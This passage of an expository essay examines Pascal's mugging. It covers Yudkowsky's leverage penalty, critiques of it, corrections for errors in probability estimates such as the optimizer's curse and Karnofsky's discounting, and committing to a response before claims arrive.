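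One commenter under Yudkowsky's 2007 post proposed that a receiver simply treat enormous stakes as improbable, arguing that anyone who can imagine 3↑↑↑↑3 victims can also imagine a probability of 1/3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky answered that no law of nature prevents small causes from having large effects. The first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and could not just assume it wouldn't because so many deaths must be improbable. He also considered giving lower priors to hypotheses that need a lot of computing time and memory. A mind with those priors might conclude that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation.

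### Few people can control many

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason in a comment under the same post. He wrote that in a world where a vast number of people are in danger, their fate should have little correlation with what any random person claims to be able to do. Yudkowsky realized that this followed from counting, since 3↑↑↑↑3 people can't all have sole control over one another's existence.

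*Pascal's Muggle* makes the argument more exact. Suppose that no one's fate depends on more than ten decisions of similar weight, and that no such decision depends on more than ten people. Each person then has at most 100 controllers, so a population of N contains at most 100N pairs of controller and controlled. Someone who controls X people accounts for X of those pairs, so at most 100N/X people can control that many. That is a fraction 100/X of the population, whatever its size. People who know nothing about their own place in the world should therefore put their chance of controlling X others at no more than 100/X. This is the leverage penalty, a prior inversely proportional to the number of people one could affect.

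Leaving aside the factor of 100, the leverage penalty assigns a starting credence of 1/N to a claim that N lives depend on the receiver. The expected number of lives at stake is therefore one, whether N is a million or a googolplex. The gang in Russell's sequel could always overcome a victim's scepticism by promising more, but here a larger promise lowers the credence by the same factor as it raises the number of lives. The mugger can improve the offer only by producing evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the expected number of lives to 1,000, whatever N is.

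The penalty is not enough by itself, because one expected life for five dollars is still a bargain. A receiver could even ask the mugger to save one five-hundredth as many people for a penny. The credence would rise 500-fold, so the penny would still buy one expected life. The sum of expected lives over all possible numbers of people would also have no limit, because a 1/N chance of saving N people adds one life, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 people adds another, and so on.

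Yudkowsky therefore multiplies the leverage penalty by the complexity penalty. Each hypothesis then adds at most its complexity weight to the expected-value sum, and these weights total at most 1. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits to specify, the offer is worth about 10⁻³⁰ of a life without supporting evidence. Raising that to one life would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10³⁰.

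Yudkowsky argued that the two penalties are compatible by describing a reality in which both would be true frequencies. In that reality, every universe that a program can generate exists, each universe's share of reality halves with every additional bit in its program, and the causal elements within a universe divide its share equally. Some commenters dismissed this as untestable. Yudkowsky replied that he was not claiming it was true, only that two theories are compatible if some possible reality satisfies both.

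### What experience can overcome

One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis. The table shows how many bits it takes to raise a prior of 1/N to even odds.

| Number of people affected, N | Bits of evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A million | 20 |
| Eight billion, about everyone now alive | 33 |
| A googol | 332 |
| A googolplex | about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ |

Yudkowsky applies the penalty to humanity's influence on the future. The galaxies within reach contain on the order of 10⁸⁰ atoms, and he very loosely uses the same number for the centuries of life they might support. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. If that future depends on them, and each future life could depend on as many as ten such matters, the prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10¹¹ × 10/10⁸⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence.

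Ordinary experience supplies the evidence needed to overcome the leverage penalty, if people take it at face value. If the future holds 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, only about 10¹¹ of them would include the experience of having an organic body on Earth, so looking around a room is enormously more probable for an Earthling than for anyone else. Someone who also claims to be one of the 10,000 people whose work will save that future needs only about 23 more bits of evidence, because nearly all the improbability lies in being an Earthling. Future civilizations might run simulations of their ancestors, and an experience like this might occur in 10²⁰ simulations for every real instance. The influence a person could expect to have would then shrink by a factor of 10²⁰, but could still be very large.

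Gwern's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty would make people absurdly pessimistic about smaller matters. If a trillion future people will live with the results of global warming, the prior that humanity can do anything about it would be around one in a trillion. That calculation ignores how many people share the control. Eight billion people are almost 1 percent of a trillion, so if they are jointly responsible, the penalty is closer to one in 100. Even the full penalty for a trillion people would take only 40 bits of evidence to offset.

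By Yudkowsky's estimate, a person could not receive enough evidence to overcome a leverage penalty of a googolplex to one. He supposes that a brain takes in a million bits a second for a century, and that each bit has at least a one in a trillion chance of being wrong. The strongest possible evidence would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1 followed by 4 × 10¹⁶ zeros. He allows for a ratio with as many as 10²⁶ zeros, but a googolplex has 10¹⁰⁰. Long before the evidence became strong enough, it would be more likely that the person's neurons had rearranged themselves by accident and produced a false experience.

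### Refusing to believe an open sky

The Muggle in Yudkowsky's title applies the penalty strictly. A mugger in shabby clothes offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the Muggle refuses. The mugger's clothes then turn into black robes full of tiny galaxies, a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the street scream. The Muggle now believes in the mugger's powers but still refuses, because under the penalty no evidence could show that a googolplex lives depend on the five dollars.

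A few days later a colleague at the Muggle's physics institute finds simple equations that exactly fit all the telescope data on dark energy. The equations imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. That would put everyone now alive in a position to affect a googolplex people, so the Muggle concludes that the equations must be wrong.

Hanson's reasoning allows a less foolish response in both cases. The counting argument limits how confident people can be that they occupy one of the few positions of control, not how large the world is or what a being outside it can do. The physicists could therefore accept the equations but doubt that they live at the beginning of such a future, since almost everyone who seemed to would be mistaken. That doubt would be no easier to overcome, but they would not have to reject good physics.

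The Muggle can also pay without believing. Yudkowsky supposes that the sky opens, and that this is at least a billion times as probable if the mugger is telling the truth as if he is lying. If the mugger offers to save N lives, credence in the offer rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N. That is still practically zero, but the offer is now worth a billion expected lives. This calculation ignores the complexity penalty, so with a 100-bit story the evidence would have to be far stronger than a billion to one to justify payment. The Muggle's behavior now depends entirely on the strength of the evidence. Yudkowsky admits he finds it a bit suspicious to hand over money while being sure that the payment does nothing.

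Yudkowsky would prefer to say, as his own character does when the sky opens, "You turned into a cat," a private joke about seeing something that should not be possible. Someone with good priors should practically never meet strong evidence for a hypothesis they had put at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If they do, the prior was most likely badly wrong, and they should reconsider it rather than mechanically multiply it by the likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky compares this to mathematics, where a person may give a theorem a 50 percent chance, then raise it to 90 percent after seeing a lemma that makes it obvious, because nobody can work out everything their beliefs imply.

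The mugger in the dialogue points out that if seeing the sky open would change the receiver's mind, the receiver should already give the story a probability that isn't absurdly small, and so should pay now. Yudkowsky's character admits that his position is logically inconsistent and accepts this. He still requires the mugger to produce the evidence, not just ask him to imagine it.

Critics have found this reply weak, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose a receiver expects that seeing the sky open would raise his credence in the claim to one in 1,000, and puts the chance of ever seeing that at one in 10¹². His present credence must then be at least one in 10¹⁵. He can work this out before the sky opens, so limited computing power doesn't justify a lower credence. Even a one in 10¹⁵ chance of saving a googolplex lives is worth far more than five dollars.

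How people would bet also suggests that few of them really hold the prior. After opening the sky, the mugger might add that if he is telling the truth about the googolplex lives, an unlikely candidate will win the next election. Most people would consider a small bet on that candidate at long odds. Someone who still gave the mugger's story a probability of a billion divided by a googolplex would have no reason to.

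Others keep ordinary probabilities and change the rule for deciding. Robbers carry guns and not bananas because people hand over money to guns, and a person who pays for wild stories will hear more of them. So a receiver should refuse the bare story even if its probability is much higher than one in a googolplex. After the sky opens, the receiver should pay, because nobody would go to such trouble to cheat a stranger out of five dollars, and a habit of paying in such cases invites no fraud. Defenders of the penalty can answer that a few extra fraudsters are a trivial burden next to any ordinary probability of saving a googolplex lives. The best response to that is that a policy is shared by everyone who reasons in the same way, including people in the worlds the mugger claims to control, so the harm from a bad policy grows with the size of the world too. That makes the comparison harder but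 doesn't settle it. (A later section takes up rules that receivers fix in advance.)

### Is the penalty a patch?

A commenter under *Pascal's Muggle* called the leverage penalty a patch over two theories that don't work together, one about what to believe and one about what to do. Another asked why decision theory should affect which physical models are probable. A receiver who lowers a probability because acting on it would be inconvenient is no longer trying to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

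The charge of reasoning from a wanted decision to a belief is fair against one of Yudkowsky's two arguments. He says that his expected values can converge only if he gives the mugger's story a probability of about 1/N or less. He rejects the idea that opposite possibilities cancel out, as he did with the threat in 2007. (A later section returns to that idea.) The charge doesn't apply to the other argument, Hanson's, because it would give the same fraction to someone who didn't care about the N people.

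Some defenders accept the charge and say that every prior rests on a similar choice. People can't justify the preference for simple hypotheses from experience without already assuming it, and they adopt it because they could learn nothing without some such assumption. The comparison is limited, because the preference for simplicity guides every prediction and has an excellent record, whereas nobody has tested a penalty of one in a googolplex.

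Hanson's argument also has a gap when the population is infinite. Gwern notes that everybody could then affect any number of people. If the people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the first could control the first googolplex of them, the second could control the next googolplex, and so on. Everyone would then control a googolplex people, and nobody would have more than one controller. Yudkowsky replies that if problems arise only with infinity, the fault may lie with infinity. This reply is weak for a receiver who thinks the universe may well be infinite, as some cosmologists do.

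### Victims the count leaves out

The penalty assumes that the receiver might have been one of the victims, so a mugger can weaken it by choosing victims the receiver could less plausibly have been.

Commenters proposed several threats that would avoid most or all of the leverage penalty. Under Yudkowsky's 2007 post, one imagined a threat to a single giant mind whose death matters as much as the deaths of 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Under *Pascal's Muggle*, another imagined a threat to make one person suffer for a vast number of years. Both threats have only one victim, so if the receiver might equally have been the victim or the controller, the penalty is only one bit. A third commenter, under the 2007 post, suggested a factory farm with even more pigs than the threatened number of people. If the receiver might have been a pig, then being human is strong enough evidence to cancel the penalty, and if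 not, the penalty never applied. The mugger could do the same with human victims by telling each of them that they are a victim, because a receiver who had not been told would know they were not one.

*Pascal's Muggle* answers the cases of the pigs and the informed victims by arguing that no experience is distinctive enough to cancel a penalty of 1/3↑↑↑3. Among so many beings, a great many would have the same experience by accident, through hallucination or a chance arrangement of matter. For the giant mind and the very long life, Yudkowsky suggests counting causal events rather than people. Any mind that suffers so much must contain a vast number of events, and a randomly chosen event would almost never be the one that determines all the others. But the counting argument loses much of its appeal with this change, because it is much stranger to suppose that one might have been any event in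 the universe than that one might have been any person.

In another commenter's example, a mugger runs simulations of human civilization one after another. In each run he offers a few people the chance to pay five dollars to keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex runs. A sizable fraction of all people could then affect a googolplex others, so the penalty would seem not to apply. But each later run would have to receive a speck for every earlier refusal. Long before the googolplexth run, a run would be due far more specks than its inhabitants' eyes could hold in a lifetime. By then a refusal would almost never make a difference, which fits the counting argument's assumption that only a limited number of decisions can settle one person's fate.

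If every mugging, real or false, has one target and ten bystanders, all eleven people should give the mugger's story the same credence, because real muggings make up the same share of the muggings each group sees. This answers a similar problem that bystanders seem to raise: they have no control over the googolplex lives, so they might escape the penalty and believe the mugger when his target does not.

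### Worlds with more people in them

The penalty assumes that people should reason as if chosen at random from everyone who exists, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, also makes a world more probable in proportion to its population. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a world has one person or two, and everyone can bet on the result. Mennen, in *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, a follow-up to a 2017 critique, argues that people who value everyone's winnings equally should risk up to $2 to win $1 on the two-person world, because two people win if they are right.

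Under a rule that makes a world with N people N times as probable, that factor cancels the 1/N chance of being the one who controls the rest. The mugger's offer is again worth N lives multiplied by a probability that hardly depends on N.

Mennen imagines N copies of the receiver. A being from outside the Matrix, disguised as an ordinary mugger, visits one of them and will kill the others unless that one pays. The copies all reason alike, so the receiver is choosing a policy for all of them, including the one visited. The choice can therefore save the others without requiring the coincidence that the receiver is the right copy.

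Defenders replied that a receiver must also consider a world with N copies and no such being, where one copy in 10¹⁰ meets an ordinary fraud. Always paying in that world would cost N/10¹⁰ copies five dollars each. These losses and the lives at stake in the other world both scale with N, so N cancels, and refusing is better because the world with only frauds is vastly more probable. Mennen then imagines N² copies, N of whom meet a real being with power over N others. Defenders can answer with N² copies who meet only frauds, Mennen with N³ copies, and so on. Whether the receiver should pay depends on where the list of worlds stops, and Mennen compares this to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ⋯, which never settles.

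Mennen concludes that the mistake is valuing each additional life equally without limit, and that value should be bounded. The exchange weakens the penalty only for those who accept self-indication or judge whole policies by their total effects. But a defender who rejects both has to accept other conclusions that the same reasoning supports. One is Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument, as a commenter pointed out in 2007. It holds that humanity probably won't last very long, because few people in a very long history would be as early in it as we are.

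A finite total amount of existence would also solve the problem. In 2007 the commenter Wei Dai proposed giving people less weight the more information it takes to locate them in the universe, so that the weights could never add up to more than the probability of the universe itself. Yudkowsky asked whether the value of his life would then rise if he put a huge arrow in orbit pointing at himself. Dai replied that it would, though his neighbors' lives would gain almost as much. Mennen considers a similar scheme, in which each person has a share of everything that exists. If a receiver thinks their own share is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, no one can control more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as much. A mugger who claims to control 3↑↑↑3 times as much is therefore implying that the receiver's share is far smaller than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which the receiver can doubt. Mennen sees no strong reason to think that existence comes in such shares.

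### Scaling belief to the offer

Gwern reaches a penalty of the same form without counting people, by asking how a mugger could exploit each possible rule. If credence falls more slowly than the offer grows, the mugger only has to raise the offer. If it falls faster, he can divide one large offer into many small ones. Say credence in an offer of x units is 0.1/x². An offer of 1,000 units for a payment of 1 has an expected value of 0.0001, so the receiver refuses. If the mugger instead makes 1,000 offers of one unit for 0.001 each, each offer has an expected value of 0.1, and the receiver accepts them all.

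Gwern concludes that credence should fall exactly in proportion to the offer, and wrongly says that dividing an offer would then change nothing. With a credence of 0.1/x, the single offer is worth 0.1 and costs 1, so the receiver refuses it, but each of the 1,000 small offers is also worth 0.1 and costs only 0.001. Yudkowsky's haggling over a penny exploits the same weakness. Dividing an offer makes no difference only if credence doesn't depend on the offer's size, and a receiver with that credence is the easiest to exploit by raising the offer. A receiver can protect against division by applying the penalty to everything one mugger claims to control, since a mugger who lies about the first unit is probably lying about the rest.

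Gwern also argues that a receiver who starts out too trusting will learn from each broken promise, so the total loss is limited. This argument works for promises the receiver can check, but he could never see a mugger break a promise to save people outside our universe.

Another suggestion is that 3↑↑↑↑3 has a short description only because our notation happens to suit it, and that other languages would need a description as long as the number itself. Such languages exist, but any general programming language can express repeated exponentiation with a fixed amount of extra code. A language in which the number took that long to describe would have to be extremely complicated, so the preference for simplicity would give it almost no weight.

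### An honest speaker

In the earlier model of liars who know the receiver's rule, credence above the cap also falls in proportion to the size of the claim, but only because liars make large claims. The leverage penalty doesn't depend on lying, and it applies even when nobody has made a claim, as with the physicist's equations.

The speaker's honesty matters only as evidence. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a woman's friend would falsely tell her that a billion lives depended on her alone, whether by lying or by honest mistake. If the friend does tell her this, her credence should rise from one in a billion to about one in 1,000. She should think her friend is almost certainly wrong, but she should still do what the friend asks, because the expected stakes are a million lives. If a stranger were equally likely to say this whether or not it was true, her credence would stay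 at one in a billion.

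## Errors in the receiver's own estimate

The woman with the honest friend knew that a false report had a one-in-a-million chance. Real receivers have to guess such numbers, and their guesses vary widely. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes someone estimating the chance of a future technology who first thinks of one in 10,000, then of one in 100, and settles on one in 1,000 as a compromise. If a million units depend on that chance, the expected value is 100, 10,000 or 1,000 units, depending on the guess. The receiver has to allow for errors in a credence reached this way, as with a reading from an inaccurate instrument.

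### The best of many estimates

Suppose a donor compares three projects that are all worth nothing. The donor's estimates have normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The donor will back the project with the highest estimate, and that estimate is 0.85 too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The average overestimate grows with the number of options, to about 2 for 30 projects and 3.2 for 1,000. The arithmetic is the same as for the campaigner who shows the best of 100 readings, except that here the receiver does the selecting.

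The curse is weaker when the options differ more in value. If the three projects are worth 1, 0 and −1, the donor picks the best one 73 percent of the time and overestimates the chosen project by 0.54 on average. If they are worth 3, 0 and −3, those figures become 98 percent and 0.07. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of a simulation error that had made the effect look much smaller in the original paper.

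GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* reports that a critic, Noah Haber, made the same objection to its recommendations, arguing that the programs that pass its bar will tend to be those whose estimates were too high by chance. Someone who hears many claims of enormous stakes has this problem too. Suppose 30 strangers make Pascal the same promise, the right credence for each is 10⁻¹⁶, and Pascal's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The stranger who seems most honest will typically get a credence of about 10⁻¹⁴, which is 100 times too high.

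Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a prior for the true values, treat each estimate as evidence, and choose the option with the highest average value after updating. A donor with many comparable projects can learn the prior from them. Suppose the estimates for 100 projects have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 2, and the donor knows that errors account for 1 of that. The true values then have a variance of about 1, so the donor should move every estimate halfway toward the average. This method is called hierarchical analysis. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who co-wrote a paper with a similar remedy a year after Smith and Winkler's, notes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that both papers use it. Coverage Critic objects that the method needs records of past estimates and measured results, which rarely exist for unusual causes.

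### An offer fitted to the estimate

The projects in these examples have the same value whatever the donor thinks of them, but a mugger can hear the estimate before deciding what to promise.

Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ in a mugger's honesty, but Pascal is equally likely to estimate 10⁻¹⁵, 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻¹⁷. If the mugger always promised 3 × 10¹⁵ days, the offer would be worth 0.3 days, and Pascal would give up his wallet only when he overestimated, one time in three. Russell's gang instead promises 1.5 days divided by whatever credence Pascal states, so he always pays, even when he has overestimated tenfold and the offer is worth only 0.15 days.

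Russell asks whether Pascal could do better by planning for his own mistakes. In the simplest version, half of all muggers deserve a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and half deserve 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal's guess is equally likely to be either figure whichever kind he meets. The table shows how many days the gang's offer is worth in each case, compared with 1 day for the wallet.

| Pascal's guess | Days promised | Worth if the right credence is 10⁻¹⁶ | Worth if it is 10⁻²⁰ | Average |
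|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 | 0.00015 | about 0.75 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 15,000 | 1.5 | about 7,500 |

Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest to him and pay the ones who seem less honest, which he finds bizarre. This happens because his guess is no evidence about the mugger but determines the size of the promise. When he guesses 10⁻²⁰, there is an even chance that he has underrated the mugger by a factor of 10,000, in which case the promise is 10,000 times larger than it needed to be.

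The result depends on the two credences staying the same however much the mugger promises. If liars are more likely than honest speakers to name huge figures, a promise 10,000 times as large is a reason for doubt. If that doubt cut both credences by a factor of 10,000, the second offer would also be worth only 0.75 days, and Pascal should refuse both.

Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and keep the average credence of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. But if he states that figure, the gang will promise 3 × 10¹⁶ days, which gives an expected value of 1.5 days, and he will pay. His friend Arnauld adds that real people have some ability to judge honesty, so they should respond somewhat to how a mugger looks and sounds, but they can misjudge how much to respond.

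Allowing for errors in his own estimate gives Pascal limited protection. When he guesses a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, he should halve the expected value he calculates, which is enough to make him refuse a return of 50 percent. But the expected value of the offer from Bostrom's mugger was 100 times the value of his wallet, and half of that is still 50 times as much as the wallet is worth. To refuse, Pascal would have to believe that he greatly overestimates tiny probabilities.

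Arnauld suggests a reason to think that estimates of very small probabilities are too high on average. Suppose a person's estimates are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If the right credence is 10⁻¹⁵, estimates of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ average 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is too high. But whether Pascal should raise or lower an estimate he has already made depends on his prior. Suppose he estimates 10⁻¹⁵. If the right credence is equally likely to be 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁴, it also averages 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, and he should raise his estimate. If, among muggers, 10⁻¹⁶ is ten times as common as 10⁻¹⁵, and 10⁻¹⁵ ten times as common as 10⁻¹⁴, the average is 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, and he should lower it.

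Russell concludes that allowing for error changes which promises are large enough, but some still are. Any discount is finite, so the gang can make up for it by promising more. A finite discount is more useful in Arnauld's other example, the choice between well-understood and speculative charities, because nobody there is adjusting the stakes in response to the chooser's doubts.

### Discounting rough estimates

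A discount that grew with the size of the claim might stop the gang. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a post by Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, proposes one. Karnofsky's first example is that a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. That formula would give the first restaurant 4.70 and the second 3.97.

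Karnofsky applies the same idea to the value of acts. The unit is the standard deviation of what one's acts usually achieve, and an average act counts as 0, so the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a particular act is worth X, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is s. Bayes' theorem weights the prior and the estimate by the inverse of their variances, which are 1 and s². The adjusted value is

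(0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X/(1 + s²).

If s is 1, the formula halves every estimate, and a mugger can still get any result by naming a larger number. Karnofsky argues that for a rough estimate the error grows with the claim, because the right answer "could easily be 0 or 2X". Setting s equal to X gives X/(1 + X²). Claims of 1, 10 and 100 are then worth about 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, and no claim is worth more than 0.5. A threat to harm one person should move the receiver more than a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3. (A mugger who knew this rule would claim exactly 1, a kind of response that the next section takes up.)

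Several commenters on Karnofsky's second post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, doubted that errors grow so fast. Ron Noble pointed out that, under this model, the better a charity looks, the more likely it is to be the worst ever. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the error might be half the claim, or its square root. Using half the claim would change the result little, but using the square root would change it a great deal, because the error would then grow more slowly than the claim.

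| Size of the error, s | Claim of 1 | Claim of 10 | Claim of 100 | Claim of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500,000 |
| Fourth root of X | 0.5 | 2.4 | 9.1 | about 1,000 |
| Square root of X | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | just under 1 |
| X | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

If the error grows more slowly than the square root of the claim, a large enough claim still outweighs the alternatives. Karnofsky replied that every model simplifies, that a rough estimate's chance of being entirely wrong probably remains about constant as the claim grows, and that nobody had offered a better model with different conclusions.

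In this model, independent evidence can raise the value of a large claim. If K independent estimates, each as rough as the first, all give X, their combined error is X divided by the square root of K. A claim of 100 is then worth 0.01 with one estimate, 0.99 with 100 estimates and 50 with 10,000 estimates. Karnofsky warns that cost-effectiveness estimates are seldom independent, because they share data and simplifications, and recommends checking a charity's account from different angles instead. There is usually no way to check a mugger's story.

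### Where the prior comes from

A normal prior makes very large true values practically impossible. In a comment on the second post, Carl Shulman noted that it gives values more than seven standard deviations above the mean a probability of one in hundreds of billions. Yet vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Under a standard normal prior, the probability that a charity is 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile is a decimal with more than 3,500 zeros after the point. Under such a prior, a hoax or a systematic error would always be a better explanation for an apparent success that large than a real success, even for the eradication of smallpox.

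Shulman also drew an absurd prediction from the prior. For a few million dollars a year, astronomers have found most of the asteroids large enough to cause a mass extinction. If humanity could have a long and populous future, that work was enormously valuable. Under the prior, no charitable work is that valuable, so humanity must be heading for extinction or a cramped future. Yudkowsky's Muggle made a similar mistake by rejecting good physics because it implied large stakes.

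Karnofsky used a normal prior over lives saved for simplicity, and agreed that nobody should literally hold one. A log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows the normal curve, seemed "quite defensible" to Karnofsky, who expected most heavier-tailed priors to give the same broad result. Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises, and suspected, without offering a proof, that the conclusions hold for any reasonable prior where it does.

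The test matters, but passing it isn't enough. A log-normal prior passes, but suppose that one standard deviation is a factor of about 2.7 for both the true values and the errors. A claim of a million then has an expected value of about 1,300 and a claim of a trillion about 1.3 million, so a mugger can succeed by promising more. With this prior, Karnofsky's result holds only if the error, measured in orders of magnitude, also grows with the claim.

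When the error equals the claim, an estimate of X is only 1.65 times as probable if the true value is X as it is if the true value is 0. Any rough estimate is therefore weak evidence in the model, and an enormous one leaves the prior almost unchanged. The adjusted value of a huge claim settles near the prior's average value for acts if that average is finite, but if the prior's tail is so heavy that the average is infinite, the adjusted value grows without limit as the claim does.

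Ord raised a related objection in a comment on the first post. He argued that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution is right for a mugging, because the mugger's threat is either real or empty. If a receiver gives a credence of one in a billion to a threat of 10¹² units being real, the expected stakes are 1,000 units, and the calculation uses no bell curve. Karnofsky thought the curve a more reasonable approximation for such cases than Ord did. They disagree about whether the one-in-a-billion credence should stay fixed as the threat grows. The leverage penalty is an attempt to answer that question by counting people.

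*On Priors*, an essay on the value of charitable projects, lists three ways to choose a prior's shape: using intuition, fitting observed results, and using a theoretical model. Karnofsky relies mainly on intuition trained by experience, because he thinks a formula leaves out too much of what a person knows. Coverage Critic replies that this is sensible judgment but not a Bayesian calculation, and recommends comparing several models and testing them where results can be observed.

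To fit a prior to results, the receiver must choose a comparison group. Karnofsky asks whether the estimate for a charity that treats parasitic worms should start from the average for such charities, for health charities, or for all charities. The assumed spread in cost-effectiveness matters as much. In another comment, David Barry took a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it described a charity in the top 5 percent. If the middle 95 percent of charities differ by a factor of ten, a typical one saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, the typical cost is about $4,500.

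Experience provides the least evidence about the probability of enormous results, which is the part of the prior that a mugger exploits. Someone who has seen the results of 10,000 acts, none of them enormous, can be fairly confident that fewer than one act in 3,300 has an enormous result. But that record fits about equally well with a true rate of one in a million or one in 10³⁰. The expected value of a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is a trillion days at the first rate and a trillionth of a day at the second. A receiver who prefers the lower rate needs a reason from outside the record, such as a limit on what one person can control.

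## Fixing the response before the claim arrives

Russell's Pascal plans ahead because he may misjudge a mugger. Another reason to plan ahead is that senders learn how receivers respond and choose their claims to suit. A receiver's rule for responding therefore affects which claims arrive, so the best rule can differ from the best response to a claim already made.

### Giving reports less weight than they deserve

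*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) studies this difference for receivers such as a search engine, which ranks websites whose owners adjust their pages to rank higher. The model also fits a donor who hears from many villages about their shortages. Let t be a village's true shortage minus the average. The donor gives reports a weight w and sends each village extra help equal to w times its report. The donor's loss is the square of the difference between that help and t.

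Officials exaggerate more when reports bring more help, and some are keener to do so than others. If g is an official's taste for gaming the system, compared with the average official's, the report is t + w × g. Suppose t and g are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The donor sends wt + w²g, so the average squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too little to real shortages, and the second is the error from responding to exaggeration.

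| Weight the donor gives reports, w | Average squared error | Weight that would best fit the reports this produces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores reports) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.498 | 0.92 |
| 0.59 | 0.289 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.68 |
| 0.85 | 0.545 | 0.58 |
| 1 (believes reports) | 1 | 0.5 |

A donor who believes every report does as badly as one who ignores them all. If the donor who believes them compares last year's reports with the real shortages, a weight of 0.5 will fit best. Officials then exaggerate less, so 0.8 fits the next year's reports best, and 0.61 fits the following year's. The adjustments settle at 0.68, where the donor is responding as well as possible to the reports that come in, and the error is 0.318.

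A donor who announces a weight of 0.59 and keeps to it reduces the error to 0.289. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 does almost no harm by itself, because the error barely changes near the best weight for a given set of reports. But it also makes officials exaggerate less, which makes every report more accurate. The best weight for the reports they send at 0.59 is 0.74, and a donor who switched to 0.74 after reading them would cut that year's error to 0.258. Officials who expected the switch would go back to exaggerating.

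The donor should therefore give reports less weight than they deserve, but far more than none. In this example, committing in advance reduces the error by about 9 percent, while ignoring the reports would triple it. If gaming is ten times as strong, committing in advance lowers the weight from 0.20 to 0.16 and the error from 0.80 to 0.77. As gaming becomes effortless, the best weight falls to zero. This is the case for Pascal's mugger, who can add any number of zeros without effort.

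The result depends on several assumptions. Frankel and Kartik consider only rules that multiply the report by a fixed weight, and officials whose exaggeration grows in proportion to that weight. Officials must also differ in how inclined they are to exaggerate, because the donor could subtract an exaggeration that was the same for everyone. And the donor must want to know only the true shortage. An employer reading test scores may also value the determination that goes into preparing for the test. If determination made up more than about 38 percent of what the employer wanted to measure, the best weight to fix in advance would be higher, not lower, than the weight the employer would reach by adjusting it every year.

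Fixing the response in advance also helps only if senders respond to this particular receiver. One bank among many can't change how borrowers polish their credit records, so a bank that gives those records too little weight only loses business to its rivals. A stranger who tells everyone on the street the same story won't change it because one passer-by adopts a better rule.

Committing to a weight in advance can help much more when the officials with the least need are the keenest to exaggerate. In the most extreme cases Frankel and Kartik describe, adjusting the weight each year until it settles works hardly better than ignoring the reports, while fixing the best weight in advance works almost perfectly.

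### Never paying threats

Suppose an extortionist demands 30 units from a shopkeeper and threatens to break a window worth 100, and half of such threats are real. The shopkeeper loses 30 units by paying and 50 on average by refusing, so a shopkeeper who considers only this threat should pay. But if extortionists know that the shopkeeper never pays, they have nothing to gain by making the threat. Refusing is the better policy if it reduces the number of threats by more than 40 percent.

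*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to Yudkowsky's version of the mugging. According to the post, the problem disappears for anyone who commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides.

A receiver with unbounded value needs more from a policy of refusal than the shopkeeper does. The shopkeeper could tolerate some remaining threats, because each refusal loses only 50 units. If refusing a genuine threat might kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, the policy has to prevent practically every genuine threat. It might, because refusing a fraud does no harm, so the policy only has to deter beings with real powers. A being that could simulate the receiver would presumably know the policy and see that a threat could not earn it five dollars.

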